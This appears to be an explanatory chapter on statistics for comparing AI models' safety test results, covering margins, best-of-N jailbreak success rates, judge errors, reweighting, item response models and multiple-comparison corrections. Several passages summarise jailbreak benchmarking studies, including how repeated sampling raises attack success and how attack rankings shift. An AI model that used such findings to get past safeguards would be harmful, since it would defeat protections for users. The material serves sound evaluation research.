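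To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator must first decide how large a difference would matter. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which rule out that the first model is worse or better than the second by more than this margin. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether cheaper, compressed versions of models match the originals, committed to this standard in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

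Safety decisions often need only one of the two tests, since few people would object to a replacement that turned out much safer. The non-inferiority margin is the largest increase in risk, fixed in advance, at which a model still counts as no less safe than another. A new model passes if the upper end of the interval for the increase is below the margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, and 95% intervals for both questions to be slightly stricter about equivalence, the possible results include these:

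| Increase in failure rate, new model minus old | Safer model | Equivalent within 2 points? | New model no less safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | New | Not shown | Shown |
| −1 to +1.5 | Unresolved | Shown | Shown |
| +0.5 to +1.5 | Old | Shown | Shown |
| −1 to +3 | Unresolved | Not shown | Not shown |
| +1.3 to +5.1 | Old | Not shown | Not shown |
| +2.5 to +6 | Old | Ruled out | Ruled out |

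With an interval of −1 to +3, the new model might be slightly safer than the old one or worse by more than the margin, so the test has shown neither harm nor similarity. Four times as many cases with the same average result would give an interval of 0 to +2, which is still borderline for both questions. The fifth row shows the result of replacing F with G. The evidence shows that G is less safe, but not whether the increase in risk is above 2 points.

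Large tests often produce results like the one in the third row, though it may look contradictory. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored more than 60,000 responses to test whether models become less safe inside scaffolds, software that organises a model's work into steps. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant, and both were equivalent to no change within the 2-point margin Gringras had preregistered. The other scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1), a clear difference. In a separate experiment, changing factual questions from multiple choice to open-ended lowered scores by 1.0 point. That result was not significant, and Gringras notes that it did not establish equivalence either.

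An average can also hide changes in individual models. The scaffold with the large effect lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If these had been the only two models, the average change would have been an increase of 1 point.

### Who should set the margin

The margin expresses how much extra risk is acceptable, so statistics can't determine it. Model A fails 0.8% of cases, so a margin of 2 percentage points would allow its replacement to fail 2.8% of them, three and a half times as many. Over a million similar requests, that would mean 20,000 more failures. This might be tolerable if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

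Narrower margins require many more test cases. If A and its replacement both truly fail 0.8% of cases, an unpaired test needs about 1,200 cases per model for an 80% chance of showing that the replacement's failure rate is at most 1 percentage point higher than A's. With a margin of 0.1 points, it needs about 124,000 per model.

Published equivalence margins vary widely, and their justifications do not always carry over to safety. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a 10-point margin because its designers allowed that tolerance when sorting puzzles by difficulty. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages but counted as equivalent because the differences were at most 4.8 points. A margin can also be too wide for the question being asked. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a 5-point margin that was meant to rule out an effect that could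 be as small as 5 points.

When a margin is chosen matters as much as its size, since anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin that fits them. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to alter the internal activity of tool-using models, a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper reports this as exploratory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have met. It presents these figures as limits on how large an effect could be, without claiming equivalence.

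A developer has an interest in a wide margin, because it makes it easier to call a new model no less safe. The margin is better set by whoever bears the risk or has to answer for it. That could be a company buying a model for its own use or, if failures would harm other people, a public authority, including one that has to apply a legal test of similar safety. They will need the evaluator's help to relate test scores to harm, because a point on one test may represent far more harm than a point on another. Sometimes even the evaluator can't do this. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't estimate how often incidents would happen in real use, so nobody can convert a 2-point margin on it into a number of incidents.

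Evaluators can make disagreements about the margin easier to settle by reporting results for several margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its main margin at 5 points and repeated the tests at 3 and 7. Publishing the interval is better, because readers can then apply their own margin. A reader who accepts an increase of up to 4 points could approve the model with an interval of −1 to +3, while one with a limit of 2 would ask for more testing.

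## Comparing models that were tested differently

Evaluators could compare F and G case by case because both models were given the same test. Scores from different developers are rarely as comparable. One developer may allow a single attempt per prompt and another a hundred, and their prompts and judges may differ too. Even a precise interval for the difference between two such scores can make the less safe model look safer.

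Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacker has and what the attacker is allowed to do. They require a comparison to have conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that the rates measure those probabilities accurately.

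They compare this to preferring a new drug because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, which would be a mistake however large the trial. Using the same procedure for both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Testers comparing toxic speech in English and French need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts. And if a benchmark has leaked into one model's training data, it no longer measures the same thing in both models.

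### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker achieved, which can be much higher than the share of attempts that worked. The main example in the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 study that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation, it collected 392 responses to each prompt (eight from each of 49 settings of the model), picked the one that looked most harmful and had the judge evaluate only that one. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, it collected one response per prompt.

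If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

When p is 1% and K is 392, this comes to about 98%. The same method would score 1% if testers counted a single response instead of the best of 392, so the figures of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature. The judge counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, using about 50 attempts and a somewhat different judge. Much of that method's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

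Giving two models the same number of attempts removes the mismatch, but which one ranks as safer can still depend on that number. Suppose model H has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt, while model J always fails on 4% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts on which H fails at least once | Prompts on which J fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
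| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 4% |

H looks twice as safe as J on one attempt and sixteen times worse over 50, and both results are correct. A company that worries about ordinary users, who ask once, should prefer H, and one that worries about persistent attackers should prefer J. Companies can't make this choice from the single-attempt rates alone, because those rates don't show how failures are spread across prompts.

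Real models lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of failure rates across prompts with a beta distribution. It follows that the share of prompts still unbroken shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

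α is estimated from the results for individual prompts. If half the prompts were still unbroken after 100 attempts and α was 0.4, about 20% of all the prompts would still be unbroken after 1,000. Evaluators can therefore compare a model tested with 100 attempts per prompt to one tested with 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which puts each prompt's observed success rate into the formula for K attempts, had an average error of 12.0 points. Its estimates tend to be too low because it assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Feng and colleagues' method depends on the beta distribution being a reasonable fit, and its predictions apply only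 to the prompts, attack and judge that produced the data.

Working downwards is easier. If a tester recorded c failures in n attempts at a prompt, the chance that a random K of those attempts would include at least one failure is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. Two failures in 100 attempts give a 19% chance of at least one failure in 10. A developer who keeps the result of every attempt can thus report a rate for any smaller number, and a reader can compare it with a competitor's rate for the same number.

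Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much a single attempt can miss. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. Their main judge was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each request 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

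They also reversed the ranking of two attack methods on another model, Vicuna 7B. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a science-fiction template, when rewriting could use up to 25 responses per request and the template only one. When each could use up to five, the rates were 16% for rewriting and 66% for the template, though they had also cut the number of separate searches from five to one. They found no such reversal in the overall ranking of the three models they tested.

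*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of the single prompts but only 7.9% of the multi-turn attacks, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15. Which of the two looks safer to a buyer therefore depends on which test the buyer sees. But the two tests used different prompts, so the attacker's persistence may explain only part of the reversal. It can't easily explain Nova's lower multi-turn rate, since a chance to try again shouldn't make an attacker less successful.

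### When the judge's errors differ

Even with the same prompts and the same number of attempts, two models' scores are comparable only if the judge treats them alike. A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Together they determine the rate that the tester will observe, on average:

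observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%. On the first system's responses, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so the observed failure rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. On the second system's responses, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so the observed failure rate is 60%. The judge is right about 80% of responses in both cases, so a check of its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between the systems.

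The distortion persists when failures are rare. If both systems truly failed 1% of the time, the same judge would record failure rates of 16.6% and 30.6%. The gap would still be 14 points, and nearly all the recorded failures would be false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same earlier study of jailbreaks, the choice of judge reversed the order of the models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

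*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. In a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, the judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. The title overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which are unusually hard cases. For the same reason, we can't tell from the labels how many failures that first judge missed. But the HarmBench judge's accuracy differed between the two models, so it isn't safe to assume that a judge's errors are the same for every model.

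False positives distort results more when testers make more attempts per prompt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses at random, and testers count a prompt as broken when any of 392 responses is flagged, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 98% of prompts. A model that really failed on 1% of responses would get the same score from a judge that made no errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that sampling many responses inflated attack success rates in this way, and recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

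### When the judge's errors are shared

A judge that errs equally on both models is much less of a problem. Suppose the observed failure rates of models L and M are 8% and 12%. The judge never misses a failure, but it wrongly flags somewhere between 0% and 5% of safe responses, at the same unknown rate for both models. Solving the formula above for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

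| Judge's false-positive rate | True rate for L | True rate for M | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 |
| 2.5% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 4.1 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.2 |

L's range is 3.2% to 8.0% and M's is 7.4% to 12.0%. The ranges overlap, but if the judge has the same false-positive rate on both models, L is safer by 4.0 to 4.2 points whatever that rate is. The models could have the same true rate only if the judge made fewer errors on L than on M. If its error rate could differ between the models, M's true rate minus L's could be anywhere from −0.6 to 8.8 points, and the comparison would be unresolved. These ranges don't include sampling error.

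More generally, when the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same for both models,

observed difference = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true difference

Such a judge shrinks the measured difference between models but still ranks them correctly if it flags real failures more often than safe responses. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can recover the true difference by dividing the measured difference by the bracketed term. This correction comes from a 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language-model judges.

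Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates makes the comparison worse if the judge's error rates actually differ between the models. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers and much better at grading Qwen's, and the correction magnified the effect of this difference.

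The remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's responses, including some that the judge passed, and to estimate the judge's errors separately for each model. In the biology test, the best method that did this correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was too high. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor.

Checking whether the judge's errors differ significantly between the models is not enough. In mathematics, Fiedler found no significant difference in the judge's quality, and the two models were almost exactly level. Yet the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The labelled sample may have been too small to detect a difference in the judge's quality.

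### Carrying results to the same target distribution

Tests also differ in their mix of cases. Suppose models P and Q both face plain harmful requests and jailbreak attacks, but P's developer tests mostly attacks and Q's developer mostly plain requests:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on plain requests | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate on attacks | 10% | 12% |
| Share of attacks in the test | 80% | 20% |
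| Overall score on the test | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| Rate if 5% of real requests are attacks | 1.45% | 2.5% |

Q has the better overall score although it does worse on both kinds of request. The last row puts both models on the same target distribution by reweighting:

overall failure rate = sum over categories of (share of use × failure rate in that category)

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this idea to categories such as self-harm and violent extremism, weighting benchmark failure rates by how common each category is in real life. It describes the method as preserving the order of the models. The order is guaranteed to stay the same when one model is better in every category, as P is here, but when each model is better in some categories, the weights can determine which one ranks higher.

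Reweighting requires knowing the shares of real use, which developers know better than outsiders. It also assumes that the test cases within a category are like the real ones. If they aren't, changing the categories' weights can't correct the failure rates. Test designers often choose prompts because they are hard, and Conley and Chang say that their own rates reflect this kind of selection and don't estimate real-world prevalence. Prompts can also be too mild. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark and found only one where complying would clearly violate the OpenAI policy that the prompts were meant to test.

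The reweighted score may also be much less precise than the size of the test suggests. If P's test had 500 cases, only 100 would be plain requests, and a 1% failure rate would mean one failure. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, and plain requests make up 95% of the reweighted score.

Developers can avoid choosing weights by replaying real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) ran a new model on a uniform sample of past traffic and compared its rate of disallowed content with the rate observed after release. In six of nine categories, the replay predicted the rate after release better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did. But among the five categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between models, the replay did better in only two. Replayed traffic can also give the wrong rate because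 the test environment differs from the real one, for example in the tools the model can use.

Sometimes part of the target distribution has no test cases at all. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in the languages that make up 95% of its use, and nobody has tested the other 5%. If u is its failure rate in the untested languages, its overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × u

This lies between 0.95%, if the model never fails in those languages, and 5.95%, if it always does. These bounds form an identification range, like the one for unscored runs.

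Two models with the same gap in testing can still be hard to compare, because they may fail at different rates in the untested languages. If a competitor fails 3% of the time in the tested languages, its overall range is 2.85% to 7.85%, so its failure rate could be anywhere from 3.1 points lower to 6.9 points higher than the first model's. The first model would be safer in every possible case only if the untested languages made up less than 2% of use. With a larger untested share, an assumption can still show which model is safer. If neither model fails more than ten times as often in the untested languages as in the tested ones, the ranges become 0.95%–1.45% for the first model and 2.85%–4.35% for the competitor, which don't overlap. A few hundred test cases in the missing languages would be better evidence than the assumed factor of ten.

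### Anchor cases and item response models

When developers won't give up their own tests, they can add a set of shared cases, known as anchors. The simplest way to use anchors is to compare the models on those cases alone, with the same judge and the same number of attempts. This comparison is sound, but it leaves out the results from all the other cases. If F and G had shared only 100 of their 500 cases, the smallest difference that evaluators could reliably detect would be about 6 points instead of 2.7.

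Anchors can also show how much harder one test is than another, so that evaluators can use all the results. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that either common cases or common test-takers can link the tests. Common test-takers are rare in human exams because few people will take every version, but an AI model can take them all.

Suppose models R and S each fail 5% of cases, R on one test and S on another. An older model took both tests and failed 10% of R's and 20% of S's. Its odds of failing were 1 to 9 on R's test and 1 to 4 on S's, so they were 2.25 times higher on S's test. Dividing S's odds of failing by 2.25 suggests that S would have failed about 2.3% of R's test, which makes it the safer model. This calculation treats all cases within a test as equally hard and assumes that the difference in difficulty between the tests is the same for every model. If the older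 model had been trained on R's test, that test would seem too easy, making S look safer than it is.

Item response models, which psychologists developed for human exams, extend this reasoning to individual cases. A common version is

probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the case, and a is how sharply the case separates safer models from less safe ones. The Rasch model is the simpler version, with the same a for all cases. Once evaluators have estimated a and b from many models' responses, they can estimate θ for a new model from any subset of the cases, which puts models tested on different subsets on the same scale.

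This works well within a single benchmark. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten cases per model, each chosen based on the model's earlier responses, almost reproduced the full ranking of models not used in the calibration (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also applies item response models to safety tests, to avoid giving every case to every model. AIMS's *XSTest* page, from a Stanford lab, reports a Rasch model for 81 language models and 450 prompts that test for both unsafe answers and needless refusals. When a passed response and a failed one were picked at random from data held back from the fit, the Rasch model rated the passed one as more likely to pass about 90%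 of the time. But those responses were held back at random, while developers who run different tests leave out cases for reasons of their own.

Links between different benchmarks are much weaker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one general "safety ability" explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data badly. Three abilities (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, and models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on one that measures whether they answer harmless requests. A good score on one kind of test therefore doesn't establish that a model would do well on another. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, assumes in its main statistical model that all of them rank the AI models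 in the same order. Safety benchmarks don't, and the order can also change with the number of attempts, as it does for H and J.

Anchors also become less informative as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates its anchors on a panel of existing models and keeps the cases where those models' results vary enough to be informative. A new model that is much safer than the panel will pass nearly every case, so the anchors can show that it is safer but not by how much. The proposed solution is to generate harder cases when such a model appears and place them on the same scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise caution that their short tests may not remain informative for future models, and that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer cases does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use.

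A link between tests has its own margin of error, which depends partly on how many models took both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined links between capability tests, including the one between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which had only six models in common. It estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the assumed relationship would take 23 to 31 shared models. It recommends choosing the shared models or cases in advance, from across the range of scores and from different model families, instead of using whichever models happen to have taken both tests.

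## Ranking many models at once

Item response models and anchor cases can put dozens of models on one scale, and many readers will take the result as a ranking. A ranking of 10 models implies an order for each of 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). If evaluators compare every pair in 20 hazard categories, they make 900 comparisons. If all 10 models were equally safe in every category, a test at the usual 5% level would find a false difference in 1 of every 20 comparisons on average. The evaluators should therefore expect 45 false differences, any of which could lead to a headline that one model is safer than another.

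### How false findings accumulate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of comparisons. Comparing every pair of 10 models takes 45 tests. If the models were equally safe and the tests were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. The tests aren't independent, because a lucky result for one model affects all nine of its comparisons. Allowing for this lowers the rate to about 63% for one category. Over 20 categories with separate test cases, at least one false finding is practically certain.

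The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false. Suppose that 100 of the 900 comparisons involve a real difference, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The evaluators will find about 80 real differences and 40 false ones (5% of the other 800), so a third of their findings will be wrong.

The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the question. A buyer who decided in advance to compare two models makes one comparison and needs no correction, even if the evaluator tested 50 models. But picking the most striking gap from the whole ranking in effect tests every pair. Abhishek and colleagues, who compared 11 models on socially sensitive prompts, found differences in 44 of 55 pairs without a correction. The simplest correction would have required each difference to be 3.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

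### Holm's procedure

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of comparisons. With 10 comparisons and an overall limit of 5%, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. The probability of at least one false finding is then at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this without adding any assumptions. His procedure puts the n p-values in order, starting with the smallest, and compares them one at a time with

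0.05/n, 0.05/(n − 1), 0.05/(n − 2), …, 0.05/1

It counts each difference as real until a p-value exceeds its threshold, then stops and leaves all the remaining comparisons unresolved.

The thresholds can rise without pushing the probability of any false finding above 5%. Suppose m of the n comparisons are between models that are truly equal. When the procedure reaches the first of these m, it has accepted at most n − m differences, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the m p-values to be 0.05/m or less, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

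Suppose five more invented models, T, U, V, W and X, each take a test of 1,000 cases and fail 10, 14, 30, 34 and 70 of them. The ordinary unpaired test gives these results for the 10 pairs:

| Pair | Failures | p-value | Holm's threshold | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and X | 10 and 70 | below 0.000001 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| U and X | 14 and 70 | below 0.000001 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| V and X | 30 and 70 | 0.00004 | 0.0063 | Yes |
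| T and W | 10 and 34 | 0.0002 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| W and X | 34 and 70 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| T and V | 10 and 30 | 0.0014 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| U and W | 14 and 34 | 0.0034 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| U and V | 14 and 30 | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| T and U | 10 and 14 | 0.41 | 0.0250 | No |
| V and W | 30 and 34 | 0.61 | not reached | No |

Bonferroni's correction would set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for every pair, which is too strict to separate U and V, the second and third models. Holm's procedure narrowly separates them. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for comparing two failure rates, gives a p-value of about 0.022 for this pair, which is above Holm's threshold too. Because the conclusion can depend on the test, an evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results.

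Holm's procedure never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's correction, and it helps most when many of the differences are large. In Holm's example of 10 tests, four effects were zero, four were very large and two were moderate. Holm's procedure detected both moderate effects 57% of the time, compared with 44% for Bonferroni's correction.

### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose 10 models all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each takes a test of 400 cases. The standard error of each score is

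√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 1.09 percentage points

The lowest of 10 independent results that follow a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the "best" model will score about 3.3% and the "worst" about 6.7%. An uncorrected test of that gap gives a p-value of about 0.03, even though the models are identical.

The bias comes from selecting the model with the best score. Each model's score is right on average, but the model that ranks first is likely to have been lucky. Its confidence interval is unreliable for the same reason. If each of the 10 intervals has a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below the true rate, there is a 22% chance that at least one does, and the top model's interval is the most likely one. Retesting the top model on 400 new cases removes the bias and returns its expected score to 5%. A developer can exploit the same effect by submitting many variants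 of one model to a leaderboard and publishing only the best.

Models tested on few cases are especially likely to rank first or last. If ten models all have a true failure rate of 5%, and nine are tested on 2,000 cases but the tenth on only 100, the tenth will rank first or last about three times in four. If all ten were tested on the same number of cases, it would rank first or last one time in five. A model may therefore top a safety ranking because it was tested less than the others.

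### When correction hides a regression

Correcting for many comparisons makes real differences harder to find. In the example with 900 comparisons, suppose each of the 100 real differences is 2.8 standard errors, just large enough for a single test to detect 80% of the time. The choice of correction then has a large effect:

| Rule | Real differences found, out of 100 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
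| No correction | 80 | 40 |
| False discovery rate of at most 5% | about 40 | about 2 |
| Family-wise error rate of at most 5% (Bonferroni) | about 11 | about 0.04 |

Holm's procedure would do hardly any better than Bonferroni's correction here, because its threshold rises very little after 11 findings out of 900. The middle row uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k such that the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/900, and counts the k smallest p-values as findings.

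Safety evaluators can reasonably object that missing 89 real differences is worse than reporting 40 false ones. If a new model is worse at refusing to help with chemical weapons, a missed finding may put people in danger, while a false alarm may only lead to a few days of further testing. A developer could also hide a regression by adding comparisons. If it tests a new model against the old one in 20 categories, Bonferroni's correction gives a 41% chance of detecting a regression of 2.8 standard errors in a given category. Adding 80 more categories lowers that chance to 25%, even though the evidence about the original 20 is the same.

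One option is to choose a few primary outcomes before the test and correct for multiple comparisons only among those. With three primary categories, the chance of detecting the same regression in one of them is about 66%. Evaluators can screen the other 17 by flagging any category with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, then testing the flagged categories again with new cases. If nothing had changed, the screen would produce about one false alarm. This approach depends on choosing the right primary categories, since a regression in any of the others has to show up in two tests before it counts as a finding.

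Strict correction also suits some claims better than others. A developer that announces its model is the safest of 10 should have to rule out chance across all nine comparisons. Someone deciding which possible regressions to investigate needs less certainty. The false discovery rate is a useful compromise for a long list of possible regressions, but it is a poor guarantee for any single item, because a list with 95 obvious, real differences and 5 false ones would meet the 5% standard.

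The other common reply is to use a hierarchical model, which treats the models' true failure rates as a sample from a common distribution and moves each observed rate towards the average:

adjusted rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the models' real failure rates. The evaluator estimates it from how much more the scores vary than chance would explain. If 10 models have an average failure rate of 5%, a true spread of 1 percentage point and a standard error of 1.09 points each, then w is 0.46 and a winning score of 3.3% is adjusted to 4.2%. With 4,000 cases per model instead of 400, it would be adjusted to 3.5%. If the scores vary no more than chance would explain, the estimated spread is close to zero and all 10 adjusted rates are near 5%.

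This reduces the winner's bias without requiring a significance threshold. But it assumes there is no prior reason to expect any one model to differ from the others, and it can make an unusually dangerous model look more ordinary. With the same weight, a model that failed 10% of its cases would get an adjusted rate of about 7%. An evaluator who has a reason to expect one model to be more dangerous, such as a change in its safety training, should account for that reason in the hierarchical model or analyse that AI model separately.

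### When the evidence gives only a partial order

With Bonferroni's correction, T is resolved as safer than V, but U is unresolved against both. "Unresolved" therefore can't mean "equal", because T and V would then both equal U, and so equal each other. Two models can each be unresolved against a third even when one is resolved as safer than the other.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied the same problem in human preferences in 1956. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five won't notice a difference of a hundredth of a cube. If a row of cups goes from one cube to five in steps that small, they will have no preference between any two neighbouring cups, but they will still prefer the first cup to the last. Luce called an ordering with a fixed threshold like this a semiorder. In 1970, the mathematician Peter Fishburn described the more general interval order,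 in which each item has a range of any width and one item ranks above another only if its whole range is above the other's.

Both are partial orders, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. Suppose three models have risk ranges of 1%–3%, 2.5%–4.5% and 4%–6%. The first range lies entirely below the third, but both overlap the second. We can therefore rank the first model ahead of the third, but we can't place the second, or rank all three from 1 to 3, without adding something that isn't in the evidence.

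Ranges for individual models can also omit some of what paired tests have established. Suppose two developers each release two models, with failure rates of 4.0% and 5.0% for the first developer and 4.1% and 5.1% for the second. Models from the same developer tend to fail on the same cases, so the standard error of the difference is 0.4 points within each developer's pair and 0.9 points between developers. Each developer's better model is then measurably safer than its worse one, but neither better model is measurably safer than the other developer's worse model. Four ranges can't show this, because if each better model's range lay entirely below that of the same developer's worse model, at least one better model's range would also lie entirely below that of the other developer's worse model. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing a grid of pairwise results.

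More testing can turn a partial order into a complete one if sampling error is the only obstacle, but not if each model is better in some respects. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, combined eight automatic measures into one score per response and compared the distributions of scores. By their first standard, one model beats another only if it scores higher at every percentile. This often gave no clear order, so they also used a weaker standard, which requires a higher average score over the worst 1% of responses, the worst 2% and so on. Even this can leave two models unranked, because one may have the higher average over its worst 1% and the other over its worst 10%.

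One study measured how far each pair of models departs from the standard, tested all pairs with an adjusted confidence level, and merged the results into a single ranking. Flan-T5 came sixth by average win rate, a common benchmark measure, but close to last in the study's rankings because they take more account of bad responses. The merged ranking is easier to use than the pairwise results, but it doesn't show whether the tests found a difference between neighbouring models.

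### Calculating rank ranges

A rank range is the set of positions that a model could hold, given the evidence. Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025), in *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, trace the usual method to a 2013 paper by Holm. For one of m models, the range runs from

1 + (number of models resolved as safer)

to

m − (number of models resolved as less safe)

V, for example, has two models resolved as safer (T and U) and one resolved as less safe (X). Its rank is therefore between 1 + 2 and 5 − 1, or 3 to 4. The same calculation for the other models gives:

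| Model | Failures in 1,000 | Rank range with Holm | Rank range with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| U | 14 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| V | 30 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| W | 34 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| X | 70 | 5 | 5 |

The rank ranges don't show how far apart the models' failure rates are. Model X ranks one place below model W and fails twice as often, while model V could rank one place below model U with a true failure rate only slightly higher.

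How much correction the ranges need depends on what the reader wants to know. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, distinguish three questions, which for AI models would be:

- Where does this particular model rank?
- Where do all the models rank?
- Which models could be among the best few, or the worst few?

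A developer asking the first question about V needs only the four comparisons that involve V. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) notes that Holm's method for ranks corrects only for the comparisons involving one institution at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that all the ranges are right together. A buyer who chooses a model after looking at the whole table needs that guarantee.

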